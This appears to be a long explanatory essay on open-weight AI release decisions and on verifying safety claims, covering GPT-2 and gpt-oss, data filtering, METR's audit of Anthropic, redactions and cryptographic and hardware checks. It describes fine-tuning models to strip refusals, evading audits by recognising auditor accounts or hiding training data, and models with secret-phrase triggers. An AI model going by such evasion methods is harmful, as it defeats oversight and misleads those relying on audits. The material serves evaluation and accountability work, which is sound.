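In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version with 124 million because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news. It released a medium version in May and a large one in August, when it said that misuse of the large version, or a finding by one of its research partners, could still change its plan to release the full model. It released the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language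 Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that releasing GPT-2 in stages gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits as model size increased.

Two master's students at Brown University didn't wait for OpenAI and published their own version of the model to show how easily an attacker could do the same. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that Connor Leahy announced he had copied the model and would release it in defiance of OpenAI. He changed his mind, and the next year helped found EleutherAI. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay, saying such models weren't dangerous. When his team released one, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason to release them.

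When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported that researchers at Cornell University had asked people how credible they found the model's text. The medium version scored 6.07 out of 10, the large one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the large one, OpenAI was more willing to release it. Another group of partners found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

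OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI thought was too low for the detector to be used alone. The false-alarm rate matters just as much. If the detector also flagged 5% of human writing, and one article in a hundred were machine-written, then out of 10,000 articles it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. About five in six flagged articles would be human-written.

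OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. People now often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. The model may have been too weak to be worth misusing, but we can't know from the record what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. The nine-month delay probably did little harm, and it let OpenAI base its final release decision on evidence it didn't have at the start.

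### Worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI released no more open-weight language models until gpt-oss in August 2025. By then, developers of open models usually tested how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all OpenAI employees, objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker wouldn't use the released version. They therefore trained copies of the larger gpt-oss model to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and computer hacking. They assumed an attacker with expert skills and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch.

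The tests checked whether the altered model reached the level that OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. They also checked whether it could do much more than existing open models.

The extra training raised many scores in biology. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and on OpenAI's own tests the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and trailed it on the rest. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The extra training made little difference in hacking. In simulated attacks on whole networks, no model succeeded without hints.

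OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk, and published the weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the results were noisy and that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. They didn't retrain the rival open models in the same way, so they probably overstated the added risk. An error in the other direction may matter more in the long run, because the tests used the methods of 2025 and the weights will still exist when people have invented better ones.

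OpenAI also sent its method to outside reviewers. It asked them to examine its methods and results rather than repeat the training, which it later said would have taken too many resources. METR first received a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts of tests on a different model, o4-mini, to which OpenAI had applied the same method (METR, 2025). METR made 17 recommendations, and the model card lists recommendations from the reviewers that OpenAI adopted and others that it didn't. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or say whether OpenAI should release the weights. Its review is therefore evidence that the method was reasonable, but the decision about release was OpenAI's own.

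A small non-profit couldn't afford a test on this scale. It could ask a better-funded evaluator to do the retraining, or compare its model with open models that someone else has already tested this way. If its model is clearly weaker than those models in every dangerous field, it would learn little from the test.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to make a model safer to release. Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves dangerous knowledge in its weights, where further training can bring it out again. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried to keep that knowledge out from the start (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025).

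They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models with the architecture of a Pythia model on 550 billion tokens each. Before training some of these models, they removed documents related to biological threats from the data. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In the stricter version, the team removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data. In the milder version, a small language model checked some of the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or roughly $5,800 at $2 per GPU-hour.

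The team measured success with a public set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology that isn't itself dangerous. A program that always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

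The filtered models also resisted hostile retraining for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Harmless retraining on encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid the older safeguards that the team tested for comparison.

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone supplies with the question, and no combination of defences withstood every attack the team tried. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 training steps isn't much for a determined attacker, though good training material may be hard to get. The models were small, and the test questions were only proxies for real dangers. Filtering also seems to work for precise facts but not for tendencies such as abusive language, which a model can learn from almost anywhere.

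OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved several other biological datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. The two results may be compatible. A model that sees a fact 50 times instead of 100 may still learn it, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove nearly every document on the subject.

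Filtering suits a fully open developer well, because outsiders can search the published data to check that the dangerous text is gone. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies which mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they had removed or how well the filtering worked. O'Brien's team published its models, code and training data, but withheld the documents it had filtered out. Those documents came from public sources, so withholding them makes misuse less convenient but not impossible. Withholding them also did little to hinder researchers.

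### Evidence of misuse

There is little evidence of actual misuse, partly because nobody sees what people ask a model running on their own computers. A company that hosts a model, however, can read suspicious requests and report them, as OpenAI has done with phishing and hacking.

Some misuse has come to light. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found thousands of AI-generated images of child sexual abuse on one dark-web forum and reported that offenders could make them with freely downloadable software. Wallace and colleagues note that people have also posted versions of many open language models with the refusals removed. Some people download these versions for harmless reasons.

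Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread misuse of open weights to cause the catastrophic harms that worry developers most, and they warned against treating that as proof of safety. People can download much stronger models now, in December 2026, so a developer can't use that statement to show that such misuse is still absent. *Deep Ignorance* said in 2025 that there was not yet a robust science of managing these risks, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still treats the subject as a set of unsolved problems.

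### Choosing how much to release

A developer should first estimate marginal risk, which is how much more harm people could do with the release than without it. It should compare the most harmful version someone could make of its model with search engines, textbooks and the best models that anyone can download. If those already give as much help with misuse, withholding the model protects almost nobody.

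Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reasoning. They argue that a developer should ignore both how likely others are to publish the same thing and how little its own work adds to what exists, and should instead ask what decision it would want the whole field to make. Suppose that danger begins at 80 on some scale of ability, the best open model is at 60, and every developer releases any model less than 6 points above the best one available. Four releases, each 5 points above the last, will reach 80 without any developer breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

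A single developer can't undo what others have published, but if every developer uses that to justify its own releases, the field has no limit on what it releases. A developer can use marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already public, for ordinary decisions and also set a fixed ceiling, such as meaningful help for a novice trying to make a biological weapon. It would withhold any model above that ceiling, even if the previous one came close.

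Developers also have to decide how much access to give to a model. Özcan and colleagues want that access to be proportional to how safe the developer has shown the model to be.

| Who gets what | What outsiders can check | What the developer can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets a paper and test results | The reasoning, but not the scores | All use of the model |
| Chosen evaluators get supervised access | The scores, and perhaps the model's internals | All use of the model |
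| Everyone can use a hosted model | Its behaviour on any question | Single requests, accounts or the whole service |
| Approved researchers get the weights | Nearly everything about the finished model | New copies, unless somebody leaks one |
| Everyone gets the weights | The same, without asking permission | Nothing that people have downloaded |
| Everyone gets the weights, data, code and checkpoints | Also how the model came to behave as it does | Nothing that people have downloaded |

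The fourth row is less secure than it looks. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. A developer that couldn't accept full release should therefore not send out the weights at all. It can also decide separately whether to release each part of its work. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, published its models but not the documents it had removed.

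The developer should then publish its reasoning, including which harms it considered, who tested the model for them and for how long, which other models it used for comparison, who made the decision, and what would change it. It should set the ceiling before it sees the results. It should also set a date to review the decision, since a model that is dangerous today may add no further risk once other models have caught up. It may have to leave out details that would help an attacker. OpenAI, for example, described its retraining only in outline and did not release the altered models.

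### A worked decision

Suppose a non-profit has built a model that plans laboratory experiments. Releasing the weights would bring a benefit of 1 unit a month for 24 months, until newer models replace it. There is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case release would cause 1,000 units of harm beyond what people can already do. Releasing it today is worth

24 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 4.

Never releasing it is worth zero, so release looks slightly better.

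The non-profit could also test the model for three months and keep it back if the test finds the danger. Let d be the probability that the test detects the danger if it is there. Waiting then avoids an expected harm of 0.02 × d × 1,000, or 20d. It also has a cost. With probability 0.02d the test finds the danger and the public loses all 24 months of benefit. Otherwise, the public loses three months. The expected cost is

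24 × 0.02d + 3(1 − 0.02d).

| Chance that the test detects the danger (d) | Harm avoided | Benefit lost | Net gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| 0.15 | 3.0 | 3.1 | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |

Waiting for a safety test is worthwhile only if the test has more than about a 15% chance of finding the danger. A developer that announces three months of safety testing should therefore say how likely the tests are to find the dangers it fears. It could estimate this by giving the testers a model it knows is dangerous, without telling them so, and seeing whether they notice.

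Hosting the model during the test can change whether the test is worth running. Suppose the non-profit runs the model on its own website and blocks dangerous requests, safely giving the public two-thirds of the benefit. Waiting three months then loses the public 1 unit of benefit instead of 3, so even the weak test is worth running, with a net gain of about 1.

The result also depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If the chance of danger is 3% instead of 2%, immediate release and release after the weak test are both worth −6, and the non-profit should withhold the weights unless it can find a better test. If existing models already make 90% of the harm possible, the release adds only 100 units of harm, and even a perfect test wouldn't justify the delay. The non-profit should publish its estimates so that others can substitute their own. The calculation also lets benefits to laboratories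 offset harm to strangers, who might not agree to that.

### Safety or advantage

Outsiders rarely see such a calculation. They see that a developer has withheld its weights and says it did so for safety. A developer that wanted to protect its income would withhold them too and could give the same explanation.

In 2025, Özcan and colleagues note, Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4 model might carry a high risk of helping people make biological or chemical weapons, while DeepSeek released the weights of a model that did better on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues present this as one company withholding for safety what another gives away. But Anthropic would probably have kept Opus 4's weights closed without any such risk, because it sells access to its models and doesn't publish the weights of its weaker ones either. OpenAI also withheld o3's weights, even though it had judged the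 model to be below its High level. Safety could have been a reason, because retraining might have raised o3 to that level, but OpenAI could also have wanted to protect its sales.

A non-profit has the same difficulty if it has a product to sell, or a government funder that wants its own country to have the best model.

Outsiders can check whether the developer withholds only what the danger requires. If it fears misuse of the weights, it can still publish its safety tests, its conditions for release and the names of those who decided. If it withholds these too, it needs a reason other than misuse of the weights. This test catches only careless developers, because one that wants an advantage can easily publish all of that and keep the weights, which are the commercially valuable part.

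The kind of auditor that Brundage and colleagues propose could find out whether the developer tested for danger before or after it decided to sell access, and whether anyone inside had argued for release. Without one, even an honest developer may be unable to prove its case for withholding a model, because the most convincing evidence that a model can help someone make a weapon is a record of it doing so, which the developer can't publish.

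## Verifying what cannot be published

A developer with evidence it can't publish can either let a trusted, independent reader examine and report on it, or use cryptography or special hardware to prove a specific fact about a file without publishing the file. A trusted reader can judge almost anything, but the public has to rely on that reader's honesty and skill. The technical methods require less trust in people, but they work only for narrow questions, such as whether a file has changed since March.

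### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026 METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems make it much faster to build better AI systems, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. Outsiders can't measure this well, because the company keeps its newest models and the records of how it built them in-house.

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes at length METR's list of what it saw. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, staff numbers, and figures on training compute and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews and met often with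 two researchers who it believed knew the subject better than anyone else at Anthropic.

Anthropic turned down a few of METR's requests for information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's measurements and might not have noticed a mistake in them.

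METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Most, but not all, of the team held this view.

The published part of the case rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally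 well. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for that gap, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would still be working about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up to credit to AI.

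Employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports was double their answer of a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the figure is right, it is compatible with a doubling overall. Suppose that people's own work takes up half the time between having an idea and knowing whether it improves the model, and waiting for computers takes up the rest. If people do their half 12 times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

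1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) = 1.8.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months and found no evidence of significant ones. It wasn't confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other reasons METR gave for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, METR may have underestimated how much further automation will add.

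### A published conclusion without its evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information in it. METR could share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The findings depended heavily on that material, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

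Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that they could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was investigating. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic was still weighing the decision.

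The safety reason is plausible, because a list of the methods that doubled a company's speed would help any competitor that read it. But the list is also commercially valuable, so safety and commercial interest would justify the same redactions, and outsiders can't tell which was the reason in a given case. Some of what METR saw, such as staff numbers, seems less useful to a competitor than a description of a training method. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

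People can act on a published conclusion, but they need to see the evidence to find out if it is wrong. Someone who doubts the 1.9 can look at the choice of benchmarks, compare it with the 1.4 for all developers and argue for a lower figure. They can't check the team's overall judgment this way, because it also rests on the hidden material. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

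Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had described this problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argued that AI has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of a system, and that companies don't make standardised claims about that risk that an auditor could confirm. An accountant's signature is useful to people who never see the books because accountants agree on what counts as revenue. AI evaluators have no such agreement, so a second expert with the same evidence might reach a different conclusion. Publishing the evidence would also help the field develop standards.

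Anthropic allowed an alarming conclusion to be published, which suggests that it did not use its redactions to hide bad news. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast.

### The August risk report

METR also compared the public and private versions of the Risk Report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. It called this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

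The public sentence was accurate on that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2, but METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story, quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

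The company had chosen milder wording instead of deleting a passage, so no black bar alerted readers to the change, and only someone who had read both versions could notice it. The correction also came late. By the time METR published its review on 5 November, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models, which The Indian Express lists as Model 3 and Model 4.

A separate arrangement gives METR stronger rights. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would get access similar to employees'. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, says that six of them have company hardware and office space but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions,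 which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material.

Other evaluators get less access. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio has Anthropic's lowest tier, which requires the company's approval before anything is published. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The companies also choose their reviewers, so they can still exclude the ones they fear most.

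### What a redaction statement should contain

A redaction statement tells readers what was removed from a document and how much the removal matters. METR's have varied in detail. For its four-company study in early 2026, METR wrote a single sentence saying that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato listed the removed items in reply to a reader's question on the forum LessWrong. They were details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI, and he said that none of them affected the conclusions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) has a section summarising Anthropic's case and the redactions for the public version.

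A document can also omit evidence without redacting anything, so readers may think it more complete than it is. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research relied on internal tests and monitoring that it only summarised. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on specific redactions, and that METR had not reviewed whether omitting this evidence was appropriate.

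A useful statement therefore has to cover several things:

- who could remove information, on what grounds, and whether the reviewer could object publicly
- where each removal is, roughly how long it is, and what kind of material it covers
- the developer's reason for each removal, and whether the reviewer accepts it
- which conclusions depend on removed material, and whether the remaining evidence would support them alone
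- what the reviewer asked for and did not get, or never asked for
- whether the public version gives the same impression as the private one
- who keeps the full version, and when someone will reconsider the removals

For the medicines chatbot, the evaluator might write: "The developer removed 4 of our 60 pages, all from the chapter on poisons, because they contain working instructions. We agree with the removal of 3 of them. Our finding that the filter fails on rare toxins depends on the removed pages, so readers should treat it as our opinion. The removals do not affect our finding that the filter fails in French. We asked for the staff chat logs and did not get them." A hospital could use this statement even though it will never see the four pages.

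### Trade secrets in transparency laws

A trade secret is roughly any information that is valuable because others don't know it, provided its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Even a failed training method can qualify, because rivals who knew about it would save money by not repeating it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, but lets them redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and must keep the full text for five years. Developers also submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, but the law exempts these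 summaries from public-records requests.

The European Union makes a similar division. Developers that sign the safety chapter of its Code of Practice give regulators the full reports and, where needed, publish summaries without sensitive commercial information. The AI Act requires a public summary of the training data. In the official template, developers name the large public datasets they used and the main websites they copied, but they need not provide the documents themselves.

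Under all these rules the developer first decides what counts as secret, and the people best placed to object have not seen the material. Regulators have more power to see what was redacted. thezvi endorses a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full text of the METR report. A simpler remedy is for a donor to write into a grant that the non-profit may redact for safety or privacy but not to protect its commercial position. A non-profit with nothing to sell gives up little by agreeing to this.

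### Publishing a fingerprint now and the file later

The technical method that takes the least work is what cryptographers call a commitment. It uses the hash described earlier, the short string that a program computes from a file. A developer publishes the hash of a secret file and, months later, shows the file to an auditor, who recomputes the hash. If the two hashes match, the file hasn't changed since the developer published the first one.

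With SHA-256, the most common method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same hash. The best general method takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. All the world's Bitcoin miners together, making about 10²¹ attempts a second, would need about ten billion years.

A hash hides a long file much better than a short one. If a developer commits to the answer "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The developer should therefore add a long random number to the file before hashing it, and reveal both later. It should also post the hash somewhere it can't edit, such as a public archive or a newspaper, because a date on its own website is weak evidence of when it made the commitment.

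A commitment can cover a whole training corpus. At four bytes a token, the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's main mix would fill about 24 terabytes, which one processor core could hash in about seven hours at a gigabyte a second. If the developer hashes each document, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, it can later reveal one document without the rest. For a corpus of a billion documents, the auditor would need that document and about 30 hashes to confirm that the commitment covered it.

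Any developer can use this method today at almost no cost, but it doesn't show that the file is true or complete, or that anyone used it.

### Evidence that this data produced these weights

A matching hash shows that a list of training data is the original list, but not that the developer trained the model on it. If the developer makes further commitments before and during training, an auditor can check this with the checkpoint test described earlier, even when the data are secret.

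Before training starts, the developer commits to the data, the order in which the model will see it, the code, and the random numbers that set the starting weights. During training, it commits to every checkpoint and its optimiser state. Afterwards, the auditor reruns randomly chosen stretches of training between checkpoints. The auditor must choose the stretches after the developer has committed, or the developer could prepare honest records for only those. The auditor must also check the starting weights, because the developer could otherwise begin with a model it had already trained on hidden data.

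Suppose the developer used unlisted data in 5% of the stretches, and that rerunning any of these would reveal it. Sixty random checks would catch the developer with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95%.

The 60 checks would cost $4,800 at the $80 a stretch estimated for Olmicro. But if the developer hid the data in one stretch out of 1,000, they would have only a 6% chance of finding it.

In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud suggested a supplementary check that needs no retraining. A model predicts passages slightly better just after training on them, so an auditor can test whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the passages the developer claims to have just used. This helps catch a developer that listed data it never used, but it is much weaker at detecting small amounts of data that the developer used and never listed.

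Rounding is the main weakness of any such comparison. It makes honest reruns differ slightly, so the auditor has to allow some difference, and a dishonest developer can try to stay within it. Researchers have constructed false training records that passed early versions of these checks. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh showed how a developer could record its rounding decisions so that an auditor with different chips gets exactly the same result, but they demonstrated this only on small models. In 2026, an auditor with the right skills could spot-check a small non-profit model, but these methods are still being researched for the largest models.

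### Tests inside sealed hardware

Suppose an evaluator won't show the developer its test questions because the developer might train on them, and the developer won't show the evaluator its model's weights. They can run the test on a chip that keeps both the questions and the weights secret.

The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts in its protected mode, it encrypts data that leaves the processor and blocks the machine's owner from reading the protected memory. It computes the hash of the software it has loaded and signs this hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the hash with that of the test program they have both already inspected. They send in the encrypted weights and questions only after these checks pass. The program runs the test, releases the score and deletes the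 rest.

The signed record shows that a particular program ran on a genuine chip. If the program also hashes the weights, the record links the score to those weights. But everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the test program, which could leak the questions if the inspectors missed a flaw. They also have to trust whoever has physical access to the machine. In 2025 researchers showed that an attacker could extract the secret signing keys of some widely used processors by attaching inexpensive equipment to a server's memory. The hardware is therefore safer in a building that neither party controls. A developer can also submit a safer model than the one it sells, unless someone checks the hash against the model in use.

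Sealed hardware is the most developed method for testing secret models. Cloud companies rent out NVIDIA chips with a sealed mode, which usually slows large models by only a few per cent. If it reduced speed by 10%, the $384 benchmark from earlier would cost about $427. The larger expense is several weeks of work by an engineer who can set up the system and by someone else who can inspect it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

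A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a developer could prove that its secret weights produced a particular answer to a given question.

The developer commits to the weights. A program then converts the model's calculation into a long list of equations, each covering one or more multiplications or additions. The developer runs the model and computes a proof that it knows weights that match the commitment and satisfy every equation. The checker sends random challenges, which are spot checks on a scrambled version of the calculation. If one equation fails, the scrambling spreads the error so widely that a spot check will almost certainly hit it. Usually a hash generates the challenges instead of the checker, so the developer can publish a single file that anyone can check later.

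This method requires trust in the mathematics, which experts have studied closely, and in the software that writes the equations, where bugs are more likely, but not in a chip maker or an auditor. If the software leaves out an equation, a cheat can supply a false value there and still pass. The equations usually describe a version of the model with simplified arithmetic, whose answers may differ slightly from the original's.

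Proving a model's test results takes far less computation than proving how it was trained. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Proving a test of 1,000 short questions would then take at most 250 hours on one GPU, or $500 at $2 an hour, which a non-profit could afford. Another system published that year needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving the 143,000 steps used to train Pythia would take about four years, and Pythia's largest model is about a thousand times bigger than the image model. Newer systems are faster, but proving the training of large language models is still impractical.

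This kind of proof also covers only the stated calculation. If the developer proves that its model refused 1,000 requests, the proof does not show how the model would respond to the next one.

### Checking that the website runs the audited model

An audit has little value to users if the developer puts a different model on its website. Even an honest developer may switch to a compressed copy that is cheaper to run. An auditor with the weights, or supervised access to them, can check for this by sending the same questions to the audited model and to the website and comparing the answers.

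Language models choose words partly at random, so two copies of the same model will often answer the same question differently. The auditor therefore has to compare how often each answer appears. Suppose the audited model advises a patient to stop taking a medicine in 60% of its answers to one question, and the model on the website does so in 50%. The auditor would need about 390 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the auditor combines results from many questions, it needs far fewer answers to each.

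Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tried such a test in 2024 on companies that hosted Meta's open-weight Llama models. With an average of ten answers per question, the test detected typical alterations about three-quarters of the time. Of 31 services, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. The test doesn't show why they differed, and some reasons may have been harmless.

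This method costs a few dollars and works now, but it can't detect a rare change, such as a model that behaves differently only when someone types a secret phrase. A developer could also recognise the auditor's account and use the audited model to answer its questions while giving everyone else a different one. The auditor can make this harder by using ordinary accounts and mixing its questions with realistic ones. It also has to repeat the test, since the developer could switch models the day after.

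### A commitment that holds and a list that lies

Suppose the non-profit behind the medicines chatbot wants to train its next model partly on pharmacy helpline records that it is not allowed to publish. In March it writes one file containing 2,000 test questions and another listing its 40 training datasets, with a hash for each dataset. It adds a long random number to each file, posts the two files' hashes in a public archive and starts training. In September it gives the auditor the files, the random numbers and the 40 datasets.

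The model answered 1,640 of the 2,000 questions correctly, or 82%. To raise the score, a manager deletes 150 questions the model got wrong, which makes it 1,640 out of 1,850, or 89%. When the auditor hashes the shortened file, the result doesn't match the hash from March, so the auditor knows that someone changed the file, but not how. If the non-profit had also committed to a separate hash for each question, the auditor could count the 150 missing questions.

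Now suppose the non-profit was dishonest from the start. It had a 41st dataset, containing 1,000 exam questions, 600 of which were also in its test, and it left this dataset off the list in March. The model gets 98% of those 600 questions right and 82% of the others, so it scores 87% overall. In September both files match their hashes, because the list has the same omission as in March. The auditor searches the 40 listed datasets for test questions and finds none.

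| What the non-profit did | Do the files match the March hashes? | What else might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted failed questions in September | No | Nothing else is needed |
| Left a dataset off the list in March | Yes | New test questions, purchase records, staff interviews |
| Added a dataset in June without updating the list | Yes | The same |
| Committed to ten test sets and showed the auditor the best one | Yes | A count of all the hashes it posted |
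| Claimed in September to have lost the files | The auditor has nothing to compare | A copy left with the auditor in March |

The evasion in the fourth row is also possible with preregistration, but secret commitments make it easier because nobody can tell what a hash refers to. The non-profit can rule it out by numbering its commitments and agreeing to open all of them.

Records of computing power would not expose the missing dataset. At 100 tokens each, its 1,000 questions repeated ten times come to a million tokens, or one millionth of a trillion-token training run. Spot checks on the training would probably miss it too. If the non-profit used the dataset in only one of 500 stretches of training, 60 random checks would have a 12% chance of including that stretch, and the effect might still be too small to notice.

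The auditor has a better chance if it writes 500 new questions after the training has finished, because no training dataset could have contained them. The model's expected score on these is about 82%, 5 points below its score on the committed test. The standard error of that difference is about 2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the new questions might be harder, and the auditor would have to rule that out before accusing anyone. It could give both sets to a few other models. If they score the same on each, it could ask the non-profit's staff in private what else went into the training.

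## Keeping the commitment to openness under commercial pressure

An auditor who asks staff about hidden training data checks what a developer has already done. A donor who supports a non-profit for its openness also needs to know whether it will still publish in five years, when its models may be very valuable to anyone who can keep them secret. OpenAI promised openness and later reversed its policy. Ai2 kept its policy, but in 2026 it lost its chief executive and several leading researchers, and it may lose funding for building large models.

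### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI (2015) announced its founding on 11 December 2015, calling itself a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other backers had pledged $1 billion.

This bound OpenAI to do very little. It could encourage its researchers to publish, release nothing and still have kept its word. The certificate of incorporation it filed in Delaware that month was slightly firmer, and committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Delaware's attorney general, who oversees charities incorporated there, could have sued over a breach, but hardly anyone else had the right to. Even then, the words "seek" and "when applicable" would have given OpenAI an easy defence.

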